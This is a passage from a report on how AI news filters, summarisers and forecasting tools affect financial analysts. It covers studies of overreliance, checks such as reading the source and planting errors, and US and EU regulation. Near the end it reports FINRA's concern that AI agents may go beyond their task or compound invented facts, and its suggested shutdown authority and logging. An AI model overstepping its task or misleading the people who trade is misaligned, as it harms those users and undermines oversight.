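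The researchers could not see who had used Mercury. They could see which reports cited FactSet as a source, so they compared changes in those reports with changes in the others:

effect = (FactSet reports after launch − FactSet reports before) − (other reports after launch − other reports before)

The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups equally, such as the spread of ChatGPT. The researchers also adjusted for differences between analysts and for year-to-year changes at each company and broker.

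They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each report.

| Measure | Average in FactSet reports before launch | Average after launch | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sources | 19 | 24 | +26% |
| Topics | 24 | 29 | +24% |
| Analytical methods | 8 | 10 | +21% |

Charts and forecasting methods increased the most within these groups. Reports that cited FactSet also became more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement.

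Their forecasts became less accurate compared with those in other reports. The study scores each forecast of a company's earnings against other analysts' forecasts for the same company:

accuracy = (median error of all analysts over the past 90 days − this analyst's error) ÷ standard deviation of all their errors

Suppose the median error is 10 cents per share and the standard deviation is 5 cents. The average score in the study, 0.435, then corresponds to an error of about 7.8 cents. The estimated fall of 0.157 would raise the error to about 8.6 cents, still below the median. Because the score is relative, it can also fall when other analysts improve.

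Investors seem to have found the richer reports less useful. The usual increase in trading around a report was smaller for FactSet reports after the launch, by 21% of the average increase.

### Why busy analysts did worse

Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for at least two companies on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no significant fall.

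Xue and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to check and combine extra information. The average team in the study follows 22 companies. If each report has five more sources and each takes five minutes to check, the team has about nine hours of extra work every time its companies report. The sources also gave a wider mix of good and bad signs about future earnings, and reports with more mixed signs had less accurate forecasts.

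Another possibility is that the information itself had become worse. To test this, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast earnings from 66 inputs. These included counts of the good and bad signs in each report, the company's past results and other analysts' average forecast. Overall, the program was slightly more accurate than the analysts. Its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch, even when the analysts who wrote them were busy.

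This suggests that the reports still contained the information needed for a good forecast and that busy analysts made less use of it. The comparison is not quite equal, because the program received counts instead of the full text and learned from some company results that came out after the forecasts it was making, which no analyst could do. But other tests support the same explanation. The good and bad signs in the reports predicted earnings as well as before. If analysts were simply rushing, accuracy would probably have fallen more in reports published soon after an announcement, and it did not.

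The weakest part of the study is its measure of AI use, which relies on citations of FactSet. An analyst can cite FactSet for a share price chart without opening Mercury, and few of FactSet's clients had joined its preview programme for AI products. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, starting in the quarter when Mercury launched. But the launch came only two weeks before that quarter ended, and citations of a rival vendor, Refinitiv, fell rapidly over the same period, so some analysts may have changed vendors. Reports that cited other vendors showed no similar changes in richness or accuracy, so a general improvement in data tools is unlikely to explain those changes. Even so, analysts choose when to cite FactSet, and the reports that cite it may differ in other ways.

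The study also doesn't show that analysts believed wrong output. The researchers' explanation is that analysts had more information than they could weigh. Overload could cause automation bias, because an analyst with 24 sources has less time to check each one than one with 19. But the researchers did not observe what anyone checked.

### Forecasts after Bloomberg's summaries and ChatGPT

Bloomberg's summaries of earnings calls give analysts less to read, but they may not improve forecasts. *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* (Ko, Gao and Leung, 2026) reports preliminary results showing that after Bloomberg introduced the summaries, analysts' average forecasts were further from companies' actual earnings, and individual forecasts differed more from each other. Both changes were larger for large companies.

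The wider spread in forecasts suggests that analysts were not simply copying the same summary, which should have made their forecasts more alike. They may have drawn different conclusions from the same few lines or used the time they saved in different ways. Earnings may also have become harder to predict. The larger effect for large companies is consistent with the summaries playing a role, since Bloomberg's summaries covered those companies first, but large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. The result is therefore weak evidence that the summaries made forecasts worse, and it does not directly show how individual analysts used them.

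In an experiment reported in *Research*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to make individual forecasts of Nvidia's share price. Some then discussed the question with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

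Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends, which for Nvidia had been strongly upward, and that its answers sounded authoritative. People in a group may also avoid making an extreme forecast that they would have to defend.

The finding about accuracy depends heavily on one share's later price. Suppose ChatGPT leads people to raise their forecasts from $140 to $150. That makes their forecasts less accurate if the price is later $135, but more accurate if it is $155. A study of only one company can't show whether ChatGPT generally harms forecasts, even with 300 participants. The shift towards optimism is stronger evidence that the tool influenced people, since it doesn't depend on the later price. It also resembles the leaning towards Buy calls that Zhang found in three language models.

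### How summaries direct attention

Summaries can also influence which questions people ask. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested this at online meetings that Chinese companies hold after publishing their annual reports, which average about 200 pages. Most attendees are private investors, and anyone who registers can type a question.

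In April and May 2024, the researchers added a link to a five-bullet AI summary of the annual report to the meeting pages of 762 randomly chosen companies. They also produced summaries for 343 other companies but did not show them to anyone. This let them measure how often investors would have asked about the summarised topics anyway.

Companies with a visible summary received 46% more questions, according to the study. The simple averages were 19.86 questions with a visible summary and 14.27 without, an increase of 39%, so the 46% figure presumably includes statistical adjustments. When investors could see the summary, 57% of their questions matched a topic in it, compared with 50% when they couldn't.

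These averages imply that questions on summarised topics rose from about 7.1 to 11.3 per meeting, while questions on other topics rose from about 7.1 to 8.5. The summaries drew investors towards the topics they covered, but do not seem to have reduced questions on other topics. Managers also gave longer answers with more figures. The link received an average of 23 clicks per meeting, about a tenth of the number of participants, so a small group of readers could have had a large effect on the discussion.

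Investors who had asked no questions the year before were more likely to ask about a summarised topic, while those who had asked questions before tended to move to topics the summary did not cover. Professional analysts might behave more like the experienced investors, but the experiment did not test them.

Wong and colleagues show that summaries guide attention, which can help or harm. If the summary of the carmaker's results mentions van orders but leaves out the depot sale, more investors may ask about vans and fewer about the sale. The experiment did not include faulty summaries, so it can't show how often investors would have noticed the faults.

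Where a summary appears also affects its influence. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 278 people rated products after reading real or altered Amazon summaries and customer reviews. The AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews. Reviews could still change an opinion formed from the summary, but a summary could not displace an opinion formed from the reviews. Bloomberg puts its bullet points above the story, where they probably have the most influence, given this result. An analyst who then reads the story may still change their mind, but one who stops at the bullets will miss any details that might correct their first impression.

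### Misleading summaries and memory

An experiment outside finance suggests that an analyst who has listened to an earnings call might still miss an error in its summary. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary with either the correct sign or the wrong one, and then took a memory test.

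Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that 83.6% of people who read an accurate summary remembered a sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Telling people that AI had written the summary did not protect them from being misled, and neither did low trust in AI.

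SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the experiment's final analysis included 328 people, and that 96.6% of answers to a question about whether it was day or night were correct. People therefore remembered the video well in general but often replaced one detail with the version in the summary. The researchers had edited the AI text to include the wrong sign, so the experiment shows the effect of a plausible error but not how often AI makes that error.

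The result is relevant to anyone who checks summaries from memory. Suppose the finance chief says on Monday that the fire will reduce fourth-quarter production. On Wednesday, an analyst who heard the call reads a summary that says third quarter instead. The summary may alter the analyst's memory of the call and so make the error seem correct. But financial analysts know more about their companies than the participants knew about the junction, and they can reopen the transcript. A traffic sign is also a minor detail, and people may remember facts that affect their decisions more reliably.

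AI text can also improve memory. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on tests of factual knowledge than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. AI summaries that contain errors may be equally effective at teaching those errors.

### Evidence that AI improves forecasts

Several studies of analysts have found that AI makes their forecasts more accurate. Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, in *AI-powered Analysts*, found that analysts at brokers with more AI made better earnings forecasts, and that their revised forecasts gave the market more information. The improvement was larger for analysts with less experience of a company and for companies whose documents were easier to read. AI also seemed to reduce excessive optimism and the decline in quality when tired analysts make one forecast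 after another.

Brokers that invest in AI may also have more money, better data or stronger analysts, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT allows a cleaner comparison because it applied to the whole country, regardless of which analysts chose to use AI. Xue and colleagues cite a study of the ban by Bertomeu and colleagues as evidence that access to AI improves forecasts. But a month is short, and people who suddenly lose a tool may do worse than they would after time to adjust.

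*Too Much of a Good Thing?* found that analysts' accuracy rose with moderate use of AI, but that excessive reliance weakened the gain. Heavy users may, however, differ from moderate users in other ways. Low-skilled analysts improved significantly, while high-skilled ones did not. AI also helped more where analysts had little information. These last two results fit the idea that AI is most useful when it supplies skill or information an analyst lacks.

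The FactSet results are compatible with these studies in one important respect. Xue and colleagues found little or no significant harm among analysts with lighter workloads, and they don't conclude that analysts should stop using AI.

### What analysts think of these tools

In a 2025 study by Christ and colleagues, which Xue and colleagues cite, 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to adopt generative AI in their research, and 55% had concerns about accuracy or bias. Only 9% reported that it improved forecast accuracy. In a 2026 study by Blankespoor and colleagues, 54% of investors who used generative AI to process information worried about its reliability and accuracy.

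This distrust is good evidence that analysts don't accept whatever AI tells them. Some may even use it too little. An analyst who ignores a filter with 90% recall and searches by hand could easily miss more relevant documents than the filter would.

But people can distrust a tool and still depend on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on machines to save time and reduce their workload. An analyst with fifteen companies reporting in one week may think summaries are unreliable and use them anyway. People may also be unaware of a tool's influence, in which case a survey can't detect it. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment said they preferred customer reviews, but often underestimated how much the AI summary had affected their opinion.

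### Differences that could reconcile the results

Xue and colleagues suggest that removing ChatGPT and adding Mercury could both make forecasts worse because the tools do different jobs. In Italy, analysts mostly lost a general chatbot that shortened routine work, whereas Mercury gave analysts more data and charts to consider. If a tool saves an analyst 40 minutes of searching but finds material that takes 25 minutes to check, the analyst gains 15 minutes. If the material takes an hour to check, the analyst loses 20 minutes or leaves some of it unchecked.

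This reasoning applies less easily to Bloomberg's call summaries, because they are meant to reduce reading. The problem there could be that a short text leaves out context, as in the decision-flip experiments. How well a tool performs the task also matters. In a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG, people who used GPT-4 for creative product ideas performed 40% better than those without it, but people who used it to solve a business problem did 23% worse. Models have improved greatly since then, so those figures are a poor guide to current tools, but a tool can still be good at summarising a call and poor at forecasting a share price.

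A heavy workload can make AI more helpful or more harmful. Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI reduced the effects of fatigue, while the FactSet study found the most harm among busy analysts. Both findings could be true if AI helps busy people when it removes work but harms them when it adds material they have no time to check.

Less skilled people seem to gain more from good advice, as in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, but they may also suffer more from bad advice. In an experiment described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

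| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. It helped much more when the suggestion was wrong, but even then very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time. Junior and senior analysts might therefore seem to do equally well with a good summariser until it makes a serious mistake.

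Averages can hide such mistakes. Prescribing software that is usually right reduces errors overall but makes them more likely when it fails. Similarly, a broker could find that AI has made its forecasts more accurate on average, even though its analysts make more errors on the few companies whose summaries are wrong.

### Which studies measure overreliance directly

Professionals who follow wrong output are not always relying on it too much, because checking everything can cost more than it saves. Suppose checking a summary takes ten minutes, costs $20 and always catches a serious error that would cost $2,000. The check is worth doing only when the chance of such an error is above 1%. Skipping it is reasonable if the chance is 0.2%, even though the analyst will sometimes be wrong, but it is overreliance if the chance is 5%.

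To measure this directly, researchers need cases where they know the output is wrong and know what people would have decided without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a proposal to count cases in which a person first judges correctly and then changes that judgement to match wrong output. This captures commission errors well but not omission errors, because a missing alert gives people nothing to match.

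*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that researchers must also count the correct advice that people reject. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries are wrong. A reader who rejects all 100 would get a perfect score on a test that counted only commission errors (following wrong advice), despite rejecting 90 good summaries.

In another medical experiment, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). The misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while the correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence was not a reliable guide to which of their answers were right.

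| Study | What the researchers observed | Is it a direct measure of overreliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Decisions with correct, wrong and no warnings | Yes, for both errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Ratings after right and wrong suggestions | Largely, for commission errors |
| Teng and colleagues | Diagnoses after correct, misleading and no explanations | Yes, for commission errors |
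| Sim and colleagues | Memory after accurate and misleading summaries | Partly, because it tested memory and not decisions |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Forecasts of one share before and after using ChatGPT | Partly, because it depends on one outcome |
| Wong and colleagues | Questions with and without a visible summary | No, it measured influence |
| Xue and colleagues | Accuracy of reports that cited FactSet | No, it did not observe use of the tool |
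| Ko and colleagues | Analysts' forecasts after Bloomberg's launch | No |
| Kimbrough and colleagues | Forecasts at brokers with more or less AI | No |

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in medicine, often with students. Wrong output was also common in these experiments. In one, the suggestions given to radiologists were right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and then wrong for 12 of the last 40. A professional who has used a financial tool for years may know its weaknesses better, or may have come to trust it because it so rarely fails.

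A similar experiment in finance would be fairly simple for summaries. Researchers could give some analysts a full report, others an accurate summary and others a summary without an important caveat, and then compare their forecasts. Testing a filter would take longer. The analysts would need a realistic feed, with one material document left out of the ranked list but still available through search. They would also need enough ordinary work that looking for the document would take time away from it.

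## How people can check the machine's selection and summaries

Firms often guard against overreliance by having a person review the machine's output. This works only if the reviewer notices errors, and reviewers get little practice when a good tool makes few of them. If 99% of summaries are sound and a reviewer reads 20 a day, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of a day's summaries is faulty. On average, the reviewer would see one faulty summary per five-day week.

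People often overlook things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a summary is a different task, but a 1% error rate in summaries creates the same problem for the people checking them. A better tool can also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately.

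A long run of approvals therefore proves little. In three weeks the reviewer would approve about 300 summaries, of which about three would be expected to contain errors. A reviewer who catches every error has a 5% chance of finding none, while one who catches half has a 22% chance. If nobody reports an error, the tool may be better than expected or the reviewer may be missing errors.

A reviewer who sees only the summary also can't notice what it leaves out. "Operating profit rose 12%" reads perfectly well without the depot sale that produced most of the increase. A check is worth its cost when

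chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

In the previous section's example, a $20 check for a $2,000 error breaks even at an error rate of 1%, assuming the check always catches the error. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the check breaks even at 2%. A reviewer who never opens the source has almost no chance of catching an omission, so the check is nearly worthless for errors of that kind.

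### What each control can catch

| Control | Wrong claim in a summary | Fact missing from a summary | Document never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links from claims to passages | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Forming a view first | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Planted errors | Show how many reviewers catch | Show how many reviewers catch, if some are omissions | No |
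| Audits against full documents | Yes, but later | Yes, but later | Only if they include rejected documents |
| Workload limits | Give reviewers time to look | Give reviewers time to look | Give analysts time to search |
| Records | Help to explain it afterwards | Help to explain it afterwards | Help to explain it afterwards |

Most of these controls deal with summaries. To find documents that the filter rejected, a firm needs the random samples and test documents described in the earlier section on alerts.

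### Reading the source when the stakes are high

Reading the original document is the most complete check on a summary. A 6,000-word report section takes about 25 minutes to read, or $50 of an analyst's time at $2 a minute. If the summary would lead to the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and reading the source prevents 90% of those mistakes, reading pays for itself when a wrong decision costs more than about $1,100. A fund with $5 million in one company's shares loses about that much when the price falls by 0.02%.

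For most professional holdings, the money at stake justifies reading the source, and the main limit is the analyst's time. A firm can require analysts to read the source when the amount at stake exceeds a threshold, and adjust that threshold until the reading fits into the day.

How thoroughly an analyst checks a summary should depend on facts known without it, such as the size of the holding, whether a trade is planned, and the type of document (for example, a changed forecast or an auditor's resignation). If the analyst uses the summary to decide whether to read the source, a summary that leaves out the bad news also removes the reason to check it.

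The best evidence for this control comes from the decision-flip experiments, in which models changed their decisions far more often after reading a summary than after rereading the original. A similar comparison with human analysts would be more convincing.

### Linking each claim to its passage

A link to the source lets the reader compare a claim with the sentence it came from, which is a good way to catch a wrong figure, date or company name. At 20 seconds per link, checking a summary with five claims takes under two minutes.

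Links are much less useful for finding omissions, because a missing fact has no link. The linked passage can also be too narrow. In the earlier example, the finance chief kept the full-year target "subject to" the effects of a fire described in the previous sentence. A reader who sees only the linked sentence learns of a condition but not what it is, so it helps to read the sentences on either side.

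Experiments on AI explanations give some idea of how people use such links. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people use AI advice to judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results over advice alone.

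Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found a more favourable result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard maze much easier to check. Overreliance also fell when correct answers earned people more money. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), reviewed such studies and argued that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer.

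A link that opens a transcript at the right sentence makes a summary easy to check, so it is more promising than a model-written paragraph justifying the summary. But the link only helps if people use it, and the medical students in the prescribing experiment often followed wrong warnings even though they had a drug reference available. A firm can record how often its own staff open the links before they act.

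### Forming a view before seeing the summary

Analysts who write down what they expect and what would change their mind before reading a summary are less likely to let it decide for them. This takes a couple of minutes and can also expose omissions. An analyst who has written "need the date when production restarts" will notice if the summary doesn't give one.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of rule with 199 people, who chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these three designs, all meant to make people think first, reduced overreliance compared with immediately showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also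 helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

Professionals who decide before seeing the AI's advice may reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

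Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after a disagreement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are misleading, and a decide-first rule changes analysts' behaviour as follows:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Sound summaries rejected | 48 | 95 |

If analysts overrule the summaries they reject, the rule increases the number of mistakes from 88 to 125. If they instead spend ten minutes checking the source, the rule adds 57 checks and they catch ten more misleading summaries, which takes just under an hour of checking for each one. Analysts who disagree with a summary should therefore check the source document.

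### Planting errors

A firm can measure its reviewers' attention by giving them summaries it knows are wrong. Airport security does the same by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If the firm added one wrong summary a day to 20 real ones, a reviewer would see an error in about one summary in 18 instead of one in 100, which may also help them stay alert.

It takes time to measure precisely how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors in a month, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 88%. Catching 42 of 60 over three months would narrow that range to 57–81%. The firm can then estimate how many real errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors and finds seven real ones over ten weeks, about three more got through.

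This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A profit of €112 billion instead of €1.12 billion is too easy to spot. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, since a reviewer could catch every wrong figure and still not notice a missing caveat.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but they still sometimes followed wrong advice.

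The main danger is that someone trades on a planted error. The software should hold the summary back until the reviewer approves or rejects it, then immediately point out the planted error. Because of this delay, the method can't be used on traders' live feeds, so a firm would have to run a separate exercise for them with old documents.

### Auditing summaries against full documents

In an audit, the auditor reads the full document first, lists the facts that matter and then looks for them in the summary. Reading the summary first could lead the auditor to adopt its interpretation of the document. AI checkers also caught more omissions in medical notes when they first listed the facts from the conversation.

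Auditing the summaries of 100 report sections takes about 58 hours if each section takes 25 minutes to read and ten to compare with its summary. If eight of the summaries omit a material fact, the true omission rate is probably between 4% and 15%. That range is too wide to distinguish between two good products, but it would show that a claimed accuracy of 99% does not count omissions.

Audits can also find patterns that a single review would miss, such as a tool regularly leaving out warnings given at the end of a call. If the firm keeps the same 100 documents, it can repeat the test when the vendor changes its model. The tests should also include new documents, in case the vendor has tuned its product on the old ones.

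The auditor should not be the person who chose the tool. U.S. bank regulators call the general principle "effective challenge" in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The people who test a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed.

### Limiting the workload

A firm that gives one person two hours to check 20 summaries allows six minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, that person can either check 12 properly or rush through all 20. If they check 12, the firm should label the other eight "not reviewed" before sending them out. If all 20 were approved, readers couldn't tell which ones someone had compared with the source.

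Limiting reviewers' workload requires either more staff or fewer checked summaries. The evidence that it helps is indirect and mixed. Forecast accuracy fell mainly among busy analysts in the FactSet study, but interruptions and longer lists made no significant difference in the prescribing experiment. A firm that plants errors in summaries could test its limit by comparing how many its reviewers catch on busy and quiet days.

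### Recording what the software showed and hid

Records let a firm find the cause of an error, though they don't prevent it. If a carmaker's shareholder never saw the article about the Slovak factory fire, the fix could be a new source, a better tagging system or a lower threshold, and a firm without records would have to guess which.

The firm should record each document's arrival time, tags, scores, position in the list, that day's threshold and whether the user opened it. For each summary, it should keep the exact text, the version of the source, the model and its instructions, and any personal settings. It can't count on recreating the summary later, because a language model may write something different the second time.

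Storage is cheap, since keeping a thousand characters for each of 1.1 million stories a day takes about 400 gigabytes a year. Getting the scores of rejected documents is harder because the vendor holds them, so a client should ask for them before signing the contract.

### An alert an hour before a decision

Suppose a fund owns €40 million of the carmaker's shares and will decide at 14:00 whether to sell some. At 13:00 its analyst gets an alert that the company has lowered its guidance, meaning its own forecast of its results. The alert comes with a summary:

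> The carmaker cut its full-year operating profit target to €3.6 billion from €4 billion. It blamed lost production after a fire at a supplier. Normal production will resume in January.

The company's announcement contains this paragraph:

> We now expect full-year operating profit of between €3.3 billion and €3.6 billion. This includes €150 million from our insurer, which has not yet accepted the claim. Normal production should resume in January, provided that our supplier passes its safety inspection.

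| Time | What the analyst does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Writes a rule before opening the summary: hold if the new target is at least €3.5 billion and the January restart is firm, otherwise sell a quarter | A view to test |
| 13:03 | Checks where the news came from and when | A company announcement from 12:55, so it is neither old nor a rumour |
| 13:05 | Reads the summary | The rule points to holding |
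| 13:06 | Reads the whole announcement, as the fund requires for any change in guidance | The target is a range, the insurance money is uncertain and the restart has a condition |
| 13:20 | Searches for the supplier by name, without the carmaker's tag | Another customer said on Monday that it expected no parts before February |
| 13:35 | Recalculates the forecast | The rule points to selling |
| 13:45 | Asks a colleague to read the announcement without the summary | The colleague reaches the same view |
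| 13:55 | Recommends selling €10 million of shares, saves the record and reports the summary to the vendor | The fund can explain its decision |

The summary implied that the target had fallen by 10%. The middle of the company's range is €3.45 billion. Without the insurance payment it is €3.3 billion, 17.5% below the old target. Links would have shown the analyst that €3.6 billion was only the top of the range. The analyst could have found Monday's story about the supplier only through a separate search, because the carmaker's announcement did not mention it.

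The hour's delay probably cost more than the analyst's pay for that hour. If the price fell by 0.5% while the analyst was checking, selling €10 million of shares brought in €50,000 less. If the price then fell by another 4% as other investors worked out the details, the sale avoided a loss of about €400,000. The analyst couldn't know either figure at 13:00.

For a trader with only ten minutes, the most useful steps are checking where the news came from and reading the outlook paragraph in the company's own announcement, which together take about three minutes. The trader could also sell a small amount at once and decide on the rest after reading more.

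In this example, nearly every step finds an error. On most days the steps would take just as long and find nothing, so the fund has time to apply them to only a few documents.

### What U.S. rules require

U.S. law has no general rule that a professional must read the source before acting on a machine summary. The binding duties are older than these tools and apply whatever software a firm uses. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the SEC oversees, writes rules for brokers, while the SEC directly regulates investment advisers, including many fund managers.

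| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokers | A system for supervising staff that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance |
| FINRA Rule 2241 | Brokers that publish research on shares | Procedures to ensure that stated facts come from reliable information and that recommendations have a reasonable basis |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Brokers that communicate with the public | Fair and balanced communications, whoever or whatever wrote them |
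| SEC Rule 206(4)-7 | Registered investment advisers | Written compliance procedures and a review of them at least once a year |

Rule 2241 is the most relevant to sell-side analysts. A broker that published the €3.6 billion target without checking it would find it hard to argue that its procedures ensured reliable facts. Both regulators also require firms to keep certain records. Whether these include a summary depends on how the firm used it. A summary that an analyst forwards to a client is more likely to count than one the analyst only reads.

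FINRA's annual oversight reports are suggestions. FINRA released the 2026 report on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In that report, FINRA named "Summarization and Information Extraction" as the top use of generative AI among its members. This category covers condensing large volumes of text and pulling out key facts, so it includes many of the tools that brokers' analysts use.

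The 2026 report's suggestions resemble several of the controls above. The law firm Goodwin (2026) lists tests of accuracy and reliability, logs of prompts and outputs, tracking of model versions, and validation by a person. McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, points out that these practices create no new legal duties, although it expected FINRA to examine how firms managed these areas in 2026. Covington (2025) says that existing duties still apply to AI.

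FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. 25% of member firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA has roughly 3,184 member firms (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*), so about 800 had reported using it. The share of brokers' employees with access to such tools may well be higher than 25%, because large firms are more likely to buy them.

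The 2027 report covers AI agents in more detail, including the risk that they go beyond their task or build one invented fact on another. Almazora lists FINRA's suggested safeguards, which include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. An agent that only searches and summarises is already outside those systems, but it can still mislead the person who trades. FINRA warned in its 2026 report that an agent's work can be hard to trace when it involves many steps, which is a problem for research tools whose agents decide which documents to open.

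### What SEC examiners look for

The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) describes what the agency's examiners plan to look at. It states that it has no legal force and creates no new obligations. Examiners would assess whether firms had adequate policies to monitor or supervise their use of AI, including in trading and anti-money-laundering work, and whether firms described their AI accurately. The document doesn't mention summaries of news or filings.

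The SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027 on 23 October 2026 and listed "super intelligence" among the emerging technologies it would examine. The federal government now uses that term for AI in general, following an executive order in September. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) cites the law firm MoFo's view that the emphasis has moved from firms' claims about their AI to their defences against attacks that use AI, such as faked voices.

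Examiners are still interested in how staff use AI despite that change. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reported in November that examiners were asking how firms train and supervise employees on technology, including AI. Hunter also notes that the SEC has brought enforcement cases in areas its examiners had highlighted. The priorities aren't rules that a firm can break, but an examiner who finds unsupervised use of AI could treat it as a breach of the compliance rule.

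The SEC has set a similar standard for its own examiners, who are to use AI to supplement their judgement without replacing it.

### Guidance on model risk

Banks have long had separate guidance on the risk of relying on faulty models. On 17 April 2026 three U.S. bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, replaced the main version, which dated from 2011. The new guidance is mostly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

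The guidance covers only part of a news filter. The regulators define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. They exclude simple rules, and they also exclude generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

| Part of the software | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Stored keyword query | Probably not, because it follows fixed rules |
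| Trained classifier that produces relevance scores | Probably, if it is complex enough |
| Language model that writes summaries | No |
| Language model that produces relevance scores | Probably not, because the model is generative |

A bank could therefore avoid having the guidance apply to its relevance scores by replacing an older classifier with a language model, even if the new scores were less reliable. The regulators partly address this by saying that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. KPMG reported that the regulators also planned to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

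The guidance is a useful description of good practice even where it does not apply. It recommends comparing a model's output with what happened, watching for a decline in performance and considering the risks from several models sharing data or assumptions. A bank whose desks all use one vendor's feed faces this last kind of risk.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers these tools

The EU AI Act's most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which do not include most news filters and summarisers for finance professionals. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance, so it does not cover ranking news about a carmaker or summarising the company's results.

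The same software could be high-risk if a bank used it to collect news about a loan applicant and the result affected their credit assessment. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people. A bank that uses a general research tool this way could also take on the provider's legal duties.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. When they do, they will require that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. A fund whose tools fall outside the Act could still check its own reviewers against these requirements. A junior employee with no authority to reject a summary, for example, would not meet them.

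### Who answers for a vendor's error

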